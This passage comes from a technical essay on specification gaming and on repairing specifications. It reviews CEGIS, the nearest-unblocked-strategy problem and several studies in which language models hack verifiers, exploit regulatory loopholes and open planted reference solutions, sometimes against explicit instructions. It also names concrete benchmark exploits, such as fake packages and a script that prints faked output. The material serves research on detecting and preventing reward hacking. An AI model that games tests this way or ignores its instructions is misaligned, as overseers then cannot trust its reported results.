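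A repair loop changes the specification, whereas CEGIS changes the program and keeps the specification fixed. The theory of CEGIS still applies, because it treats a program as a set of things it accepts. In the version that *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) analyzes, the checker returns an element of the candidate set that is not in the target set. If the candidate is Sat(φ) and the target is the intent I, that element is a loophole. The checker does not detect when a candidate is too small, so it would accept a specification that nothing satisfies. This is why Jha and Seshia's synthesizer also receives examples from the target set, and why a repair loop needs a list of approved behaviors.

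Jha and Seshia explain that CEGIS is certain to end with the right answer if the number of candidates is finite, but may run forever if it is infinite. They also prove that always returning the smallest counterexample doesn't let the loop solve any more problems. A specification's author can make the number of candidates finite by allowing only formulas up to a certain length over a fixed set of propositions. The loop will then end, but it may have no candidates left if those propositions can't express the intent.

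Numerical limits often lead to endless repairs. Suppose the cleaning robot may cover its lens for up to 60 seconds at a time, to protect it from splashes, and the gamer exploits the full 60. The author could lower the limit to 59 seconds, then to 58.9, then to 58.89, and never finish. *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (2015) prevents this by adding a safety margin, so that each counterexample eliminates every candidate within a fixed distance of the one that failed. If each repair must lower the robot's limit by at least five seconds, there can be at most 12 repairs. The margin may also eliminate good candidates, so the loop may end without finding one.

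There are fewer guarantees for more complicated systems. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) study a loop that retrains a network on every counterexample found so far. They prove that the loop terminates for linear models and single artificial neurons, and that it can run forever for networks with an unbounded range of inputs. Whether it always terminates for networks with bounded inputs, the usual case, is still unknown. Their theory favors removing the worst violation each time, but in their experiments, repairing the first violation found was faster.

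These guarantees all assume a checker that finds a counterexample whenever one exists. No gamer can do this, and the intent oracle makes mistakes, so the repair loop stopping doesn't prove anything about the final draft.

### Forbidding one behavior at a time

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky described what tends to happen when a repair is too narrow. Suppose an agent's objective ranks some action X highest, and the programmers add a penalty meant to exclude X. The new best action may be the one most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

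His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it switches to cocaine, then to researching a drug that isn't on the banned list. When the programmers ban all forcible drugging by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run advertisements for heroin. After another patch, it goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well, until it becomes too capable for anyone to edit and thinks of altering human brains directly.

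Yudkowsky expects this pattern when three conditions hold: the agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, it has too many options for anyone to list all those close to the forbidden one, and nobody can define a good outcome exactly. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer who bans the center square can check every other square. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition.

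In the four-state model, as in tic-tac-toe, the cleaning robot has few options. If the designer forbids covering the lens, the robot can only scrub or wait, and waiting leaves the dirt in view. Scrubbing is then the best policy, so the ban appears to complete the repair, but a robot in a real building has many more options.

| Rule added to G(dirt_seen → F clean) | What the gamer does next | Wanted behavior the rule excludes |
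|---|---|---|
| None | Covers its lens | None |
| Never cover the lens | Parks facing a clean wall | Covering the lens and scrubbing from a stored map |
| Never face a wall | Stays out of dirty rooms | Scrubbing along the baseboards |
| Enter every room each day | Backs into dirty rooms with its camera pointing at the clean corridor | Leaving a room alone while people are meeting there |

Each new rule makes the specification stricter and excludes more good behavior, but the specification still allows some behavior that violates its intent. When the robot does the task as intended, it satisfies φ only 99 percent of the time, so banning tricks works only if every remaining trick succeeds less often than that.

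Yudkowsky concludes that AI systems should choose among approved kinds of strategy, rather than among everything not yet forbidden. For the robot, this could mean allowing only driving, scrubbing and docking. But it could still drive to a clean storeroom and stay there, so the specification's author would have to approve whole plans, not just individual actions. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano largely agrees but expects reasonable designers to avoid the problem. He thinks that maximizing an explicit goal while excluding some bad solutions looks so hopeless that nobody is likely to build a system that way. People who write formal specifications often do, though usually for less capable optimizers than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind.

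### Learning the general rule

Another response is to treat each ban as an example of a broader rule. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designer bans breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and so on through the colors. The suggested fix is for the robot to learn what the bans have in common and stop breaking vases. One commenter argued that a learner would tend to find the intended rule when it is simpler than the alternatives, as "don't break vases" is. The method would fail when the unwanted rule is simpler.

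Some methods generalize from a formal description of the bad strategy. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) starts with a strategy that lets the environment defeat any system, and derives temporal-logic patterns that are true of every run of that strategy. Adding the negation of a pattern to the specification excludes the strategy. If the robot covers its lens and leaves it covered, two such patterns are F G lens_covered and F G ¬dirt_seen. Negating the first gives G F ¬lens_covered, which a robot can satisfy by briefly uncovering its lens now and then. Negating the second gives G F dirt_seen, which requires the robot to keep seeing dirt forever, so in a clean office it would have to make dirt. The specification's author still has to choose which pattern to negate.

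For numerical rewards, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn the correction from comparisons. They train a policy on the draft reward, pair its runs with runs of a reference policy, such as an older controller, and ask which run in each pair is better. They keep the draft and add a learned term g:

r_new(s, a, s′) = r_draft(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

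When the draft ranks a pair correctly, a penalty keeps g close to zero. When it ranks a pair wrongly, another penalty discourages raising the reward for the better run, so g mostly lowers the reward for the worse one. The researchers then train a new policy and repeat these steps. On benchmarks of reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed all the alternatives they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. The preferences in these experiments came from a mathematical model rather than people.

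The comparisons can leave it unclear what the specification got wrong. A run in which the robot covers its lens and one in which it actually cleans differ in both the lens and the floor, so a correction that penalizes covered lenses fits the pair as well as one that penalizes dirty floors. If the correction g penalizes covered lenses, the next policy may have the robot face a wall instead, which would need another round of comparisons to correct.

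### Referring to the dirt itself

Instead of banning tricks, the author can replace the trigger *dirt_seen* with a new proposition, *dirt*, that is true whenever the floor is dirty:

G(dirt → F clean).

A robot that covers its lens, faces a wall, avoids dirty rooms or backs into them leaves the floor dirty, so these behaviors no longer help it satisfy the formula. In the two-step episode, the robot that scrubs twice still satisfies the formula with probability 0.99, while the probability for the robot that covers its lens falls from 1 to 0. This repair doesn't exclude the robot that covers its lens and scrubs using a stored map.

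The hard part is now the labeling function, which needs information about the floor that the robot can't falsify. A simulator can easily provide this because it already records where the dirt is. In an office, if the designer calculates *dirt* from the robot's own camera, the new formula has the same loophole as the old one. Ceiling cameras would be better, but the robot could still fool them by laying a cloth over the mess. A person who lifts the mats in a few randomly chosen rooms each night would be harder to fool, but would produce labels for only those rooms.

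The new formula also requires the robot to clean dirt it cannot know about or reach, such as dirt in a locked room. The author may have written *dirt_seen* to avoid this. An exception for locked rooms would remove that requirement, but it would also give the robot a reason to lock doors. Even without the exception, the robot can satisfy the formula by keeping everyone out of a clean office so that no dirt appears.

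Finally, the robot can still postpone cleaning, so the author needs a deadline, but one that is too short makes φ too strong rather than too weak. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for relaxing deadlines that are too short. In its example, an elevator must arrive within 30 seconds of a call, but its main motor has failed and the backup is slower. A model checker, which searches a model of the system for violations, finds a run in which the elevator arrives late. The algorithm extends the deadline just enough to allow that run, then checks again. It repeats this until it finds the strictest deadline that the system can always meet, perhaps 60 seconds, or reports that no deadline would work.

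This loop has a single best answer because any two deadlines can be ranked by strictness. Rules that exclude a covered lens cannot all be ranked this way, since a ban on covering the lens and a rule about dirt each permit things that the other forbids. The algorithm also takes the system's behavior as given. If the robot puts off scrubbing until midnight, the algorithm will extend the deadline to midnight, so the author should run it on a model of a robot that cleans as intended.

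### Hacker, fixer and solver

The hacker-fixer loop that Zhong and colleagues published in June 2026 automates repair for test programs. It assigns three roles to language models.

- The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, as described earlier.
- The fixer receives the successful hack and edits the tests or their environment to block it. It can't edit the task's instructions.
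- The solver attempts the task honestly on the patched version. If it passes, the loop keeps the patch. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

The solver serves the same purpose as the approved list in step 4. Without the solver, nothing would stop the fixer from writing a verifier that rejects everything. In the October 2026 successor to this system, Zeng and colleagues also use a judge to keep legitimate solutions that were mistaken for hacks from reaching the fixer.

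A shared pool lets a patch for one task spread to others. This helped on KernelBench, where all 100 tasks use the same verifier code. All of the pool's contributions to the final verifier for task 1 came from work on 13 other tasks.

To test the result, Zhong's team collected 15 known exploits from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one in the loop, attempt each several times. Gemini also attacked without hints and solved the task honestly. On KernelBench, a reference solution had been used in place of the solver, so some patches blocked honest work. The researchers later showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed, and it relaxed two of its defenses.

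| KernelBench verifier | Known exploits that passed | Attacks without hints that passed | Honest solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After iteration 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| After iteration 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The iteration 5 results show that an attack success rate can be misleading by itself. Few attacks succeeded, but mainly because the verifier rejected almost everything, including honest solutions. When the fixer relaxed the verifier to accept honest solutions again, most of the attacks succeeded again too. By the final iteration, the other defenses could stop the attacks on their own. Claude Opus 4.7 got similar final results, with no successful attacks and 92 percent of honest solutions accepted.

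The loop almost corrected the mistake itself. At iteration 11, the fixer wrote an honest solution, which failed, and then narrowed the defense responsible. Honest solutions by Gemini then passed 94 percent of the time, but those by Opus passed only 22 percent because they relied on a feature that another defense still blocked. At the next update, the fixer imported the broader defense again from tasks where nobody had made this check. A repair that spreads automatically therefore needs to be tested against an honest solution at every update.

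A simpler version of the loop, with no shared pool and a hacker that couldn't read the verifier, classified the KernelBench task as robust after two iterations, even though 52 percent of the known exploits still worked.

On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a language model served as the solver, and the gains were smaller. The success rate of known exploits fell from 50 to 39 percent, and the success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39 to 17 percent. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76 to 65 percent. In one task, debugging a statistical program, the fixer began comparing the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This caught programs that faked success, but it also rejected honest ones that had changed the calculation for good reasons. A solver that makes one attempt per patch checks only that some honest solution passes, so it can miss a patch that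 rejects others.

These tasks also have more varied weaknesses. In a similar task from the team's audit, the agent must set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the command that reports the resolutions with a script that prints them. Checking that the command is genuine does not block the other two methods.

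Some Terminal Bench tasks have flaws that no change to the tests could repair. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Patching social rules

Repairs worked less well in SocioHack, the set of 72 simulated rule systems introduced in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. A language model reads a regulation and the scoring rules and proposes a strategy, and a simulator calculates what it would earn. Whenever the model finds a successful loophole, a second model writes a rule in plain English to close it. Strategies that break a patch earn no reward, and the first model trains on the results.

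In runs of 100 iterations on five of the rule systems, the model found 12 to 65 distinct loopholes per system. It usually reached its highest score early but kept finding loopholes as patches accumulated. In the systems for drug patents and credit cards, the model's later strategies used the wording of the patches but kept the same underlying mechanism. Multiplying all the penalties in the scoring rules by 20 delayed the first loophole but did little to reduce the number of known loopholes the model eventually found.

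In four of the five long runs, the pass rate had fallen to zero by the last iteration. SocioHack had no solver, so the patches may have excluded honest strategies as well, and the zero pass rate doesn't show that the rules had become sound.

Real regulators often work in the same piecemeal way. Yudkowsky points out that when a law bans a profitable practice, a close variant that barely complies often replaces it. In the drug-patent system, the model's first patches came in the same order as real reforms. The first limited how long a patent lawsuit can delay a generic drug, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches dealt with payments to delay generic drugs, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust scrutiny in 2013. Later ones resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026.

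SocioHack probably differs from KernelBench most in what a repair could change. In SocioHack, the scoring rules and the simulator stayed fixed, so a patch could ban a strategy but couldn't remove the reason it scored so well. This is like banning covered lenses while leaving *dirt_seen* as the trigger. On KernelBench, Zhong's fixer could rewrite the program that calculated the score. For example, it ran the reference program in a separate process so that submitted code could no longer slow the reference down.

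KernelBench's intent is also easier to define than the purpose of a bankruptcy law, because a program should give the right output and run faster, and a computer can measure both. Terminal Bench falls somewhere between the two, because its fixer could rewrite the tests but each task had its own purpose and weaknesses.

Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers measured success. In KernelBench's final test, the attackers never saw the verifier and got no feedback from it, while the SocioHack model read every patch and trained against it. SocioHack's researchers counted new loopholes, and by that measure KernelBench wasn't fully repaired either, because the hacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended, even though the outside attacks had stopped working at iteration 8. Neither study varied these factors separately, so how much each one mattered is unknown.

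### Models that repair their own instructions

In *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025), the model that games a specification also repairs it. The specification is a set of written grading criteria or instructions, not a formula.

1. The model does a task under the flawed specification.
2. It explains how its answer meets the specification.
3. It rewrites the specification, with its answer and explanation still in view.
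4. It does the task again under the new version.

The rewriting prompts don't mention loopholes. In the writing experiments, the model is simply told to generate a version of the criteria for other language models to use.

Gallego planted a flaw in each specification. In the writing tasks, a note disguised as internal code said that any text containing a certain word, such as "exorbitant", would get the maximum score. Averaged over five models, 59 percent of the first answers contained the word, compared with 3.2 percent after the rewrite. Telling the models not to game the criteria, without a rewrite, reduced the average only to about 42 percent. In the coding tasks, a note said that a benchmark measured whether the agent used an irrelevant flourish, such as ending every text with a question. Two agents followed these notes in 69 percent of their first attempts and never after the rewrite,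 though each did only eight tasks.

This repair is much easier than the one the cleaning robot needs. The planted flaw was an extra passage unrelated to the rest of the specification, so the model could fix it by leaving the passage out. Most of the loopholes in temporal logic come from a condition the author omitted, which the model would have to identify. Gallego acknowledges that real flaws may be subtler and harder for the model's self-critique to detect. The SocioHack results support that concern. When asked to review the loopholes it had found, the trained model flagged only 37 percent as exploitative.

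## Measuring how many errors the search finds

A repair loop ends when the gamer stops finding loopholes, but the author can't tell from the number found how many are left. Goldweber's team used IronSpec to find ten specification bugs in six verified systems, but they could have found the same ten if the systems had contained a hundred. To estimate how many errors remain, the author needs to know the search's recall, the share of existing errors that it finds. A search that finds six errors has probably missed about one if its recall is 90 percent, and more than fifty if its recall is 10 percent.

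Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary draft contains, so the search's recall, the fraction of errors it finds, can't be measured on one. The usual solution is error seeding, in which someone plants known errors and counts how many the search finds.

### Planting errors in trusted specifications

An error-seeding experiment on specifications could go as follows.

1. The experimenter collects specifications that people have already reviewed, searches them for loopholes and repairs any that turn up.
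2. The experimenter makes copies and plants one error in each. A solver compares each copy with the original to determine whether the error made it weaker, stronger or both. The experimenter discards copies that mean the same as the original.
3. The experimenter adds some unaltered copies, which will measure false alarms. A separate team that doesn't know which copies contain errors then runs the search and judges the results as it would for a real draft.
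4. A planted error counts as found if the search returns a behavior that satisfies the altered copy and violates the original, and the intent oracle rejects that behavior.
5. The experimenter records how many runs each find took, then reports recall separately for each type of error and each budget.

The two conditions in step 4 should be counted separately. Suppose the search returns a bad behavior for 18 of 20 planted errors, but the judge rejects only 15 of those 18. Recall is 75 percent. The search missed two errors and the judge missed three, so running the search for longer wouldn't help much.

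Step 1 is difficult because existing labels can be wrong. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) checked the labels in two collections of Dafny contracts. They call a contract strong if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. In one collection's single-method files, they proved that 70.2 percent of the contracts labeled strong were weak. One contract, for a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, required only that the answer not be negative. If an experimenter had trusted these labels, the search would have kept finding errors that nobody had planted.

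The planted errors should resemble mistakes people actually make. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor with rules for producing such errors. It generates wrong answers to its questions by altering formulas to match known misconceptions, for example by deleting a G or replacing it with F. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 530 wrong. About 29 percent of the wrong answers came from assuming a G that wasn't there, 24 percent from reading a formula as stronger than it was in some other way, and 19 percent from confusion about which steps an operator covers. An experimenter could plant errors in similar proportions, although the tutor's users were choosing answers rather than writing formulas.

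Using real mistakes also means that experts don't have to imagine them. *Conceptual Mutation Testing for Student Programming Misconceptions* (2024) describes mutants built in a few weeks from thousands of incorrect student examples. These mutants outperformed ones that experts had written and refined over several years.

For the cleaning robot, suppose the trusted specification is

G(dirt → F clean) ∧ G(person_near → slow) ∧ G ¬collision ∧ (¬mopping U sign_out),

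and each trace covers one night. The table gives an example of each of four slips, with invented results for 20 errors planted in this and similar specifications.

| Slip | Altered part | What it allows | Planted | Found in 100 runs | Found in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped clause | No rule about the sign | Mopping without a warning sign | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Missing G | dirt → F clean | Cleaning once and ignoring later messes | 5 | 3 | 5 |
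| Swapped operator | F ¬collision | Hitting something at every step but one | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | (G person_near) → slow | Rushing past anyone who isn't near all night | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 20 | 8 | 15 |

The results would depend on the gamer. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for satisfying the formula gets no extra reward for hitting furniture, so it might never exploit F ¬collision. A language model given the formula might detect the wrong operator immediately.

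Some slips make a specification stronger. If the author forgets the F in the first clause, it becomes G(dirt → clean), which fails whenever the floor is dirty. A missing assumption usually has the same effect. If the robot has to clean only if the building has power, an author who leaves out that assumption will demand clean floors during a blackout. The experimenter should plant such errors too, but report them separately, because a gaming search alone can't be expected to find them.

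### Mills's estimate

Seeding also gives an estimate of how many natural errors exist, usually credited to the software engineer Harlan Mills. If a search finds s of S planted errors and n natural ones, the estimated number of natural errors is

N = n × S / s.

Suppose the search finds 15 of the 20 planted errors and 6 natural ones. It found three-quarters of the planted errors, so the 6 natural ones should be about three-quarters of all the natural errors. The estimated total is 6 × 20/15 = 8 natural errors, which leaves about two still to find.

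This estimate is imprecise when few errors are planted. If the search finds 15 of 20 planted errors, its true recall could plausibly be from 53 to 89 percent, which would put the number of natural errors between about 7 and 11. Even if the search finds all 20, the experimenter can be 95 percent confident only that its recall is above 86 percent.

The larger problem is the assumption that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. On average, the estimate equals the true number of natural errors multiplied by

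recall on natural errors / recall on planted errors.

If there are really 12 natural errors and the search finds half of them, the estimate is still 8, which is four too low. If the planted errors are harder to find than the natural ones, the estimate is too high.

The first kind of bias seems more likely when a program plants the errors. Amaral and colleagues found that Dafny contracts were significantly better at catching mutants made with operators borrowed from other tools than mutants made with the team's new operators, which came from real bug fixes. The experiment mutated programs rather than specifications, but it suggests that generic planted errors can be easier to catch than realistic ones.

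Estimating each type of error separately removes some of the bias. Suppose the six natural errors in the example are three dropped clauses and one each of the other types. With the recall figures in the table, the estimates are 3, 1, 1.3 and 5, which total about 10 instead of 8. Half of that total depends on a single planted error of scope, so the experimenter would want to plant more scope errors before relying on the total.

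### Seeding experiments on specifications

No published study appears to have planted errors in temporal-logic specifications and measured how many a gaming search found. Several related studies answer different questions. *LTLGuard* (2026) tests whether a tool can detect conflicts in a small set of deliberately inconsistent requirements. *Verification of Quantitative Temporal Properties in RealTime-DEVS* (2024) mutates timed properties to represent errors of interpretation, but uses the mutants to find out what is wrong with a model of the system. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) mutates the system and uses a temporal-logic property to judge the system's tests.

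Researchers have more material for Alloy, a language for describing software designs. *Right or Wrong* (2024) analyzes over 97,000 submissions by novices, and *Fault Localization for Declarative Models in Alloy* (2018) tests a debugging tool on 38 real faults and on 9,000 models with two planted faults each. Some of the real faults make a model too strong and others make it too weak. Testing a tool on both real and planted faults lets researchers check whether it does equally well on each, as Mills's estimate requires.

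Seeding studies on requirements written in English show that average recall can be misleading, because recall can differ widely between kinds of defect. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) planted four kinds of defect in each of 36 requirements. An automated checker caught every added escape clause, every missing acceptance criterion, 17 of the 36 vague terms, and none of the 36 extra conditions. Its overall recall was 62 percent. Some of the missed vague terms were in requirements that had already triggered the same warning, so the planted term didn't produce a new warning to count.

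Hall and Eiers (2026) report much higher recall in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. They planted 256 faults, of types based on real incident reports, in 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model translated the altered requirements into logic, and a solver compared them with the trusted versions. This detected 249 faults (97.3 percent), with recall ranging from 94 percent for wrong limits to 100 percent for suppressed alarms. But an engineer with a new draft has no trusted version to compare it with. The result shows that the translation usually preserved the fault, but not whether a search without the trusted version would have found it.

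Recall also varies by error type when a language model does the checking. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had two models look for specific kinds of error in Lean statements. Both had high recall but raised many false alarms. They were far more reliable at finding mismatched definitions, which are often visible in the text, than formalizations that subtly changed the mathematics.

Silva and colleagues provide the best measurement on natural errors because they eventually established whether each of their 3,910 contracts was strong or weak. Their tool proves that a contract is weak by finding an input on which the original program and a mutant that survived MutDafny return different outputs. For the ladder contract, a mutant that always returned 0 passed verification, although the original program returned 462 for the chosen input. The tool proves that a contract is strong by having Dafny verify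 that any two outputs the contract allows for the same input must be equal.

The automatic search found 3,055 of the 3,323 weak contracts, a recall of 91.9 percent. A smaller set of mutation operators generated 22.7 percent as many mutants as the full set on the contracts used to select the operators. The smaller set covered 91.6 percent of a separate group of 2,841 weak contracts, so most of the extra mutants from the full set added little.

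These figures use the researchers' definition of weakness, which is broader than having a loophole. A contract for finding a route between two cities would count as weak if it deliberately accepted any of several routes, even though its author would be happy with all of them. The figures also come from benchmark methods, whose specifications are simpler than one for a robot that runs all night.

### A planted loophole in Terminal Bench

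Researchers can detect the use of a loophole without a judge if they plant it in the environment instead of the specification. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, from August 2026, adds a folder named "admin" to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.1. The folder contains the reference solution, the tests and a notice describing their purpose. A program records every time an agent reads or changes those files.

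The researchers ran five models on every task with five different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5 percent of its runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 percent. A warning not to exploit any vulnerability reduced Sol's rate to 15.9 percent and GLM's to 25.0 percent, but Gemini's rose to 59.8 percent. When the prompt told Gemini not to read the folder, it still read it in 16.3 percent of runs.

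The researchers asked the agents to do the tasks, not to cheat, so these rates don't measure the recall of a gaming search. An agent that saw the folder but left it alone had still found the loophole. A gamer told to cheat would probably open the folder nearly every time, but that would reveal little about its ability to find a misplaced parenthesis in a formula. An agent may also open a file and disclose it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it.

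The rates are lower bounds on gaming of any kind, because the benchmark recorded no hack if an agent exploited some other weakness in a task without touching the folder. The researchers describe their method as sound but not complete, since every access it records is real but it misses other hacks.

They also ran four of the five models on two other benchmarks, and the results are strong evidence that loopholes differ in how easy they are to find or how tempting they are. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by writing special code for them. The four models did this on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. In EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, none of them hacked more than 2 percent. The order of the models also changed. GLM-5.2 used the planted folder most often of the four but hacked ImpossibleBench least often. An engineer who planted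 only one of these loopholes could not reliably estimate how well a model finds the others.

### Mutation and discrimination in SWE-Proof

Planted errors can also be used to test a specification directly, by counting how many wrong programs it rejects. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for the 500 bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified and ran two such checks on each specification.

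The discrimination check tests each specification against the real bug, using the code from before the fix. That code must fail to verify, because a specification that accepts it is too weak to describe the repair. Some fixes repair several things, so the researchers prepared 1,709 faulty versions across their formal languages, and the specifications rejected all of them.

The mutation check creates mutants of the correct code, each with one small change. Across these tasks and a second benchmark, the specifications rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants and accepted 211. The other 83 were neither rejected nor accepted. A specification had to reject at least 80 percent of its mutants to enter the collection. The threshold was below 100 percent because some mutants change things that the specification deliberately leaves open.

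Both results partly reflect selection, because specifications that failed a check went back for revision. Only specifications with a perfect score on the discrimination check were included, so that score can't be used to estimate how often a new specification would pass.

These checks can miss behavior that the specification leaves out. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the bug report and the code, and had it write the specification. Three model auditors then looked for several kinds of error. On average, only 3.9 percent of the specifications let a buggy version of a function they covered pass verification, but 42.5 percent failed to cover all the behavior that the bug report required. If a repair involves three functions and the specification describes one, every mutant of that function may fail verification even though the other two functions can do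 anything. Planting errors only in the specified part of the code would therefore greatly overestimate recall for such omissions.

The auditors found almost no errors in the finished collection, so the researchers couldn't measure their accuracy there. Instead, they tested the auditors on specifications that models had written during the coding experiments, which contain plenty of errors. When a stronger model repeated the audit, its three independent verdicts usually agreed. The verdicts also correlated with whether a repair had succeeded, which the auditors hadn't seen. They rejected 92.3 percent of the specifications from failed repairs, compared with 50.5 percent from successful ones.

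### Estimates without planted errors

If planting realistic errors is too difficult, the engineer can run two independent gamers and compare their finds. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones they catch the second time. The method is called capture-recapture. If one gamer finds a loopholes, the other finds b, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

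N = a × b / m.

Suppose the gamers find 12 and 10 loopholes, with 6 in common. The second gamer found half of the first one's loopholes, so its 10 finds should be about half of all that exist, which gives a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain.

The estimate is too low if both gamers tend to find the same loopholes, which can happen even when they don't share information. Suppose a specification has 10 easy loopholes, which each gamer finds with probability 0.9, and 10 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. Each gamer finds 10 on average, and they have about 8.2 in common. The estimate is then 10 × 10/8.2, or about 12, but there are actually 20. If the gamers specialize in different kinds of loophole, they have fewer in common and the estimate is too high.

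Repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt aren't independent searches, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In data from Rajan, Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked the same 49 coding tasks three times and found loopholes in 28, 29 and 28 of them. The published totals imply that it found loopholes in 21 tasks in all three runs, 8 in exactly two and 6 in just one. An average pair of runs shared about 24 tasks. An estimate based on that overlap would be about 34 hackable tasks, fewer than the 35 that the three runs found together.

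Another method needs only one gamer. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares fuzzing with a survey of species in a rainforest. Each test is like a captured insect, and each kind of behavior is like a species. If a survey keeps turning up species that nobody has seen before, many more are probably undiscovered. The Good-Turing estimate expresses this as

U = f₁ / n,

where n is the number of runs, f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, and U is the probability that the next run finds a new kind.

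Suppose an engineer runs a gamer 500 times, each run produces one behavior, and four loopholes appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run finds a new loophole is 4/500, or 0.8 percent. This is because if the engineer set aside one of the 500 runs at random, there would be a 4 in 500 chance that it had found a loophole that none of the other 499 found.

This helps in deciding when to stop searching. Another 100 runs would probably find fewer than one new loophole on average. But the 0.8 percent doesn't estimate how many loopholes remain, since it could come from one loophole or from a hundred very rare ones. It also doesn't measure harm, and a rare loophole may be the most harmful.

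If the gamer has found no loopholes, f₁ is zero and the formula gives zero, which is far too reassuring. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how to get an upper bound in this case by counting every kind of behavior, including the harmless ones. If 30 kinds each appeared exactly once in 500 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 6 percent. The first loophole would be a new kind, so the chance that the next run finds one is at most about 6 percent. This works only if the engineer sorts behaviors in a way that separates loopholes from good behavior. If the engineer sorts runs only by their labels, a robot with a covered lens may look the same as one in a clean room.

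The formula also assumes that every run searches the same way, but many gamers learn from earlier runs. Böhme tested the estimate on AFL, a popular fuzzer that builds on its most interesting inputs, in 8.2 months of total fuzzing across six programs. The estimate's bias was reasonably small and shrank as the number of tests grew. A reinforcement learner may be a harder case, because once it settles on a loophole, it exploits that loophole in every episode. The engineer should therefore count separate training runs rather than episodes.

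Even then, the Good-Turing estimate applies only to the search method that produced the runs. Fuchs's hockey players learned only two strategies in ordinary training, and each appeared many times, so the estimated probability of finding a new strategy in the next run is zero. But withholding the reward for known strategies revealed several others.

### Errors that no gaming search can find

All these estimates leave out errors that the search could never find, and more runs don't help with those.

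The most common errors are probably clauses that are too strong. A gamer can't expose them because it returns only behaviors that φ allows. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, 13.1 percent of the model's specifications rejected correct behavior. Rajan cites an audit by OpenAI in which at least 59.4 percent of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions. An engineer can measure how well the list of approved behaviors catches these errors by planting clauses that are too strong and counting how many reject something on the list.

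The search misses errors in unreachable cases for a different reason. Hall and Eiers found a dialysis requirement for what the machine must do when the pressure in a vein falls below its lower limit, but another requirement keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. No behavior that satisfies the second requirement can trigger the first. If the first had mistakenly told the machine to silence its alarm when the pressure is too low, a gamer would never return a behavior that showed the mistake. A real patient's pressure could still fall, and the machine would then follow the wrong rule. Hall and Eiers found the conflict without a gaming search, by having a solver check whether each requirement was already implied by the others.

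The hardest errors to measure are misconceptions that the author and the judge share. A judge who watches a replay may catch a misunderstanding about logic, because most people can see that a robot has ignored a mess even if they misread the formula. But if the author and the judge both believe that a floor is clean when it looks clean, and the gamer finds a robot that spreads dirty water into an invisible film, the judge will approve it. A second gamer won't correct the estimate if the same judge reviews what it finds, because the film will be missing from both gamers' lists of errors. Planted errors won't help either if the people who plant them share the belief. A judge from outside the team, such as someone who cleans floors for a living, has a better chance of noticing.

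## Whether the search holds up against stronger optimizers

Estimates of undiscovered errors, including the Good-Turing estimate, apply to one gamer working on one draft. The system that later runs on φ may train for longer, use a better algorithm or have an arm that the first robot lacked. If the gamer stops finding errors, the conclusions we can draw about the later system depend on which of these has changed.

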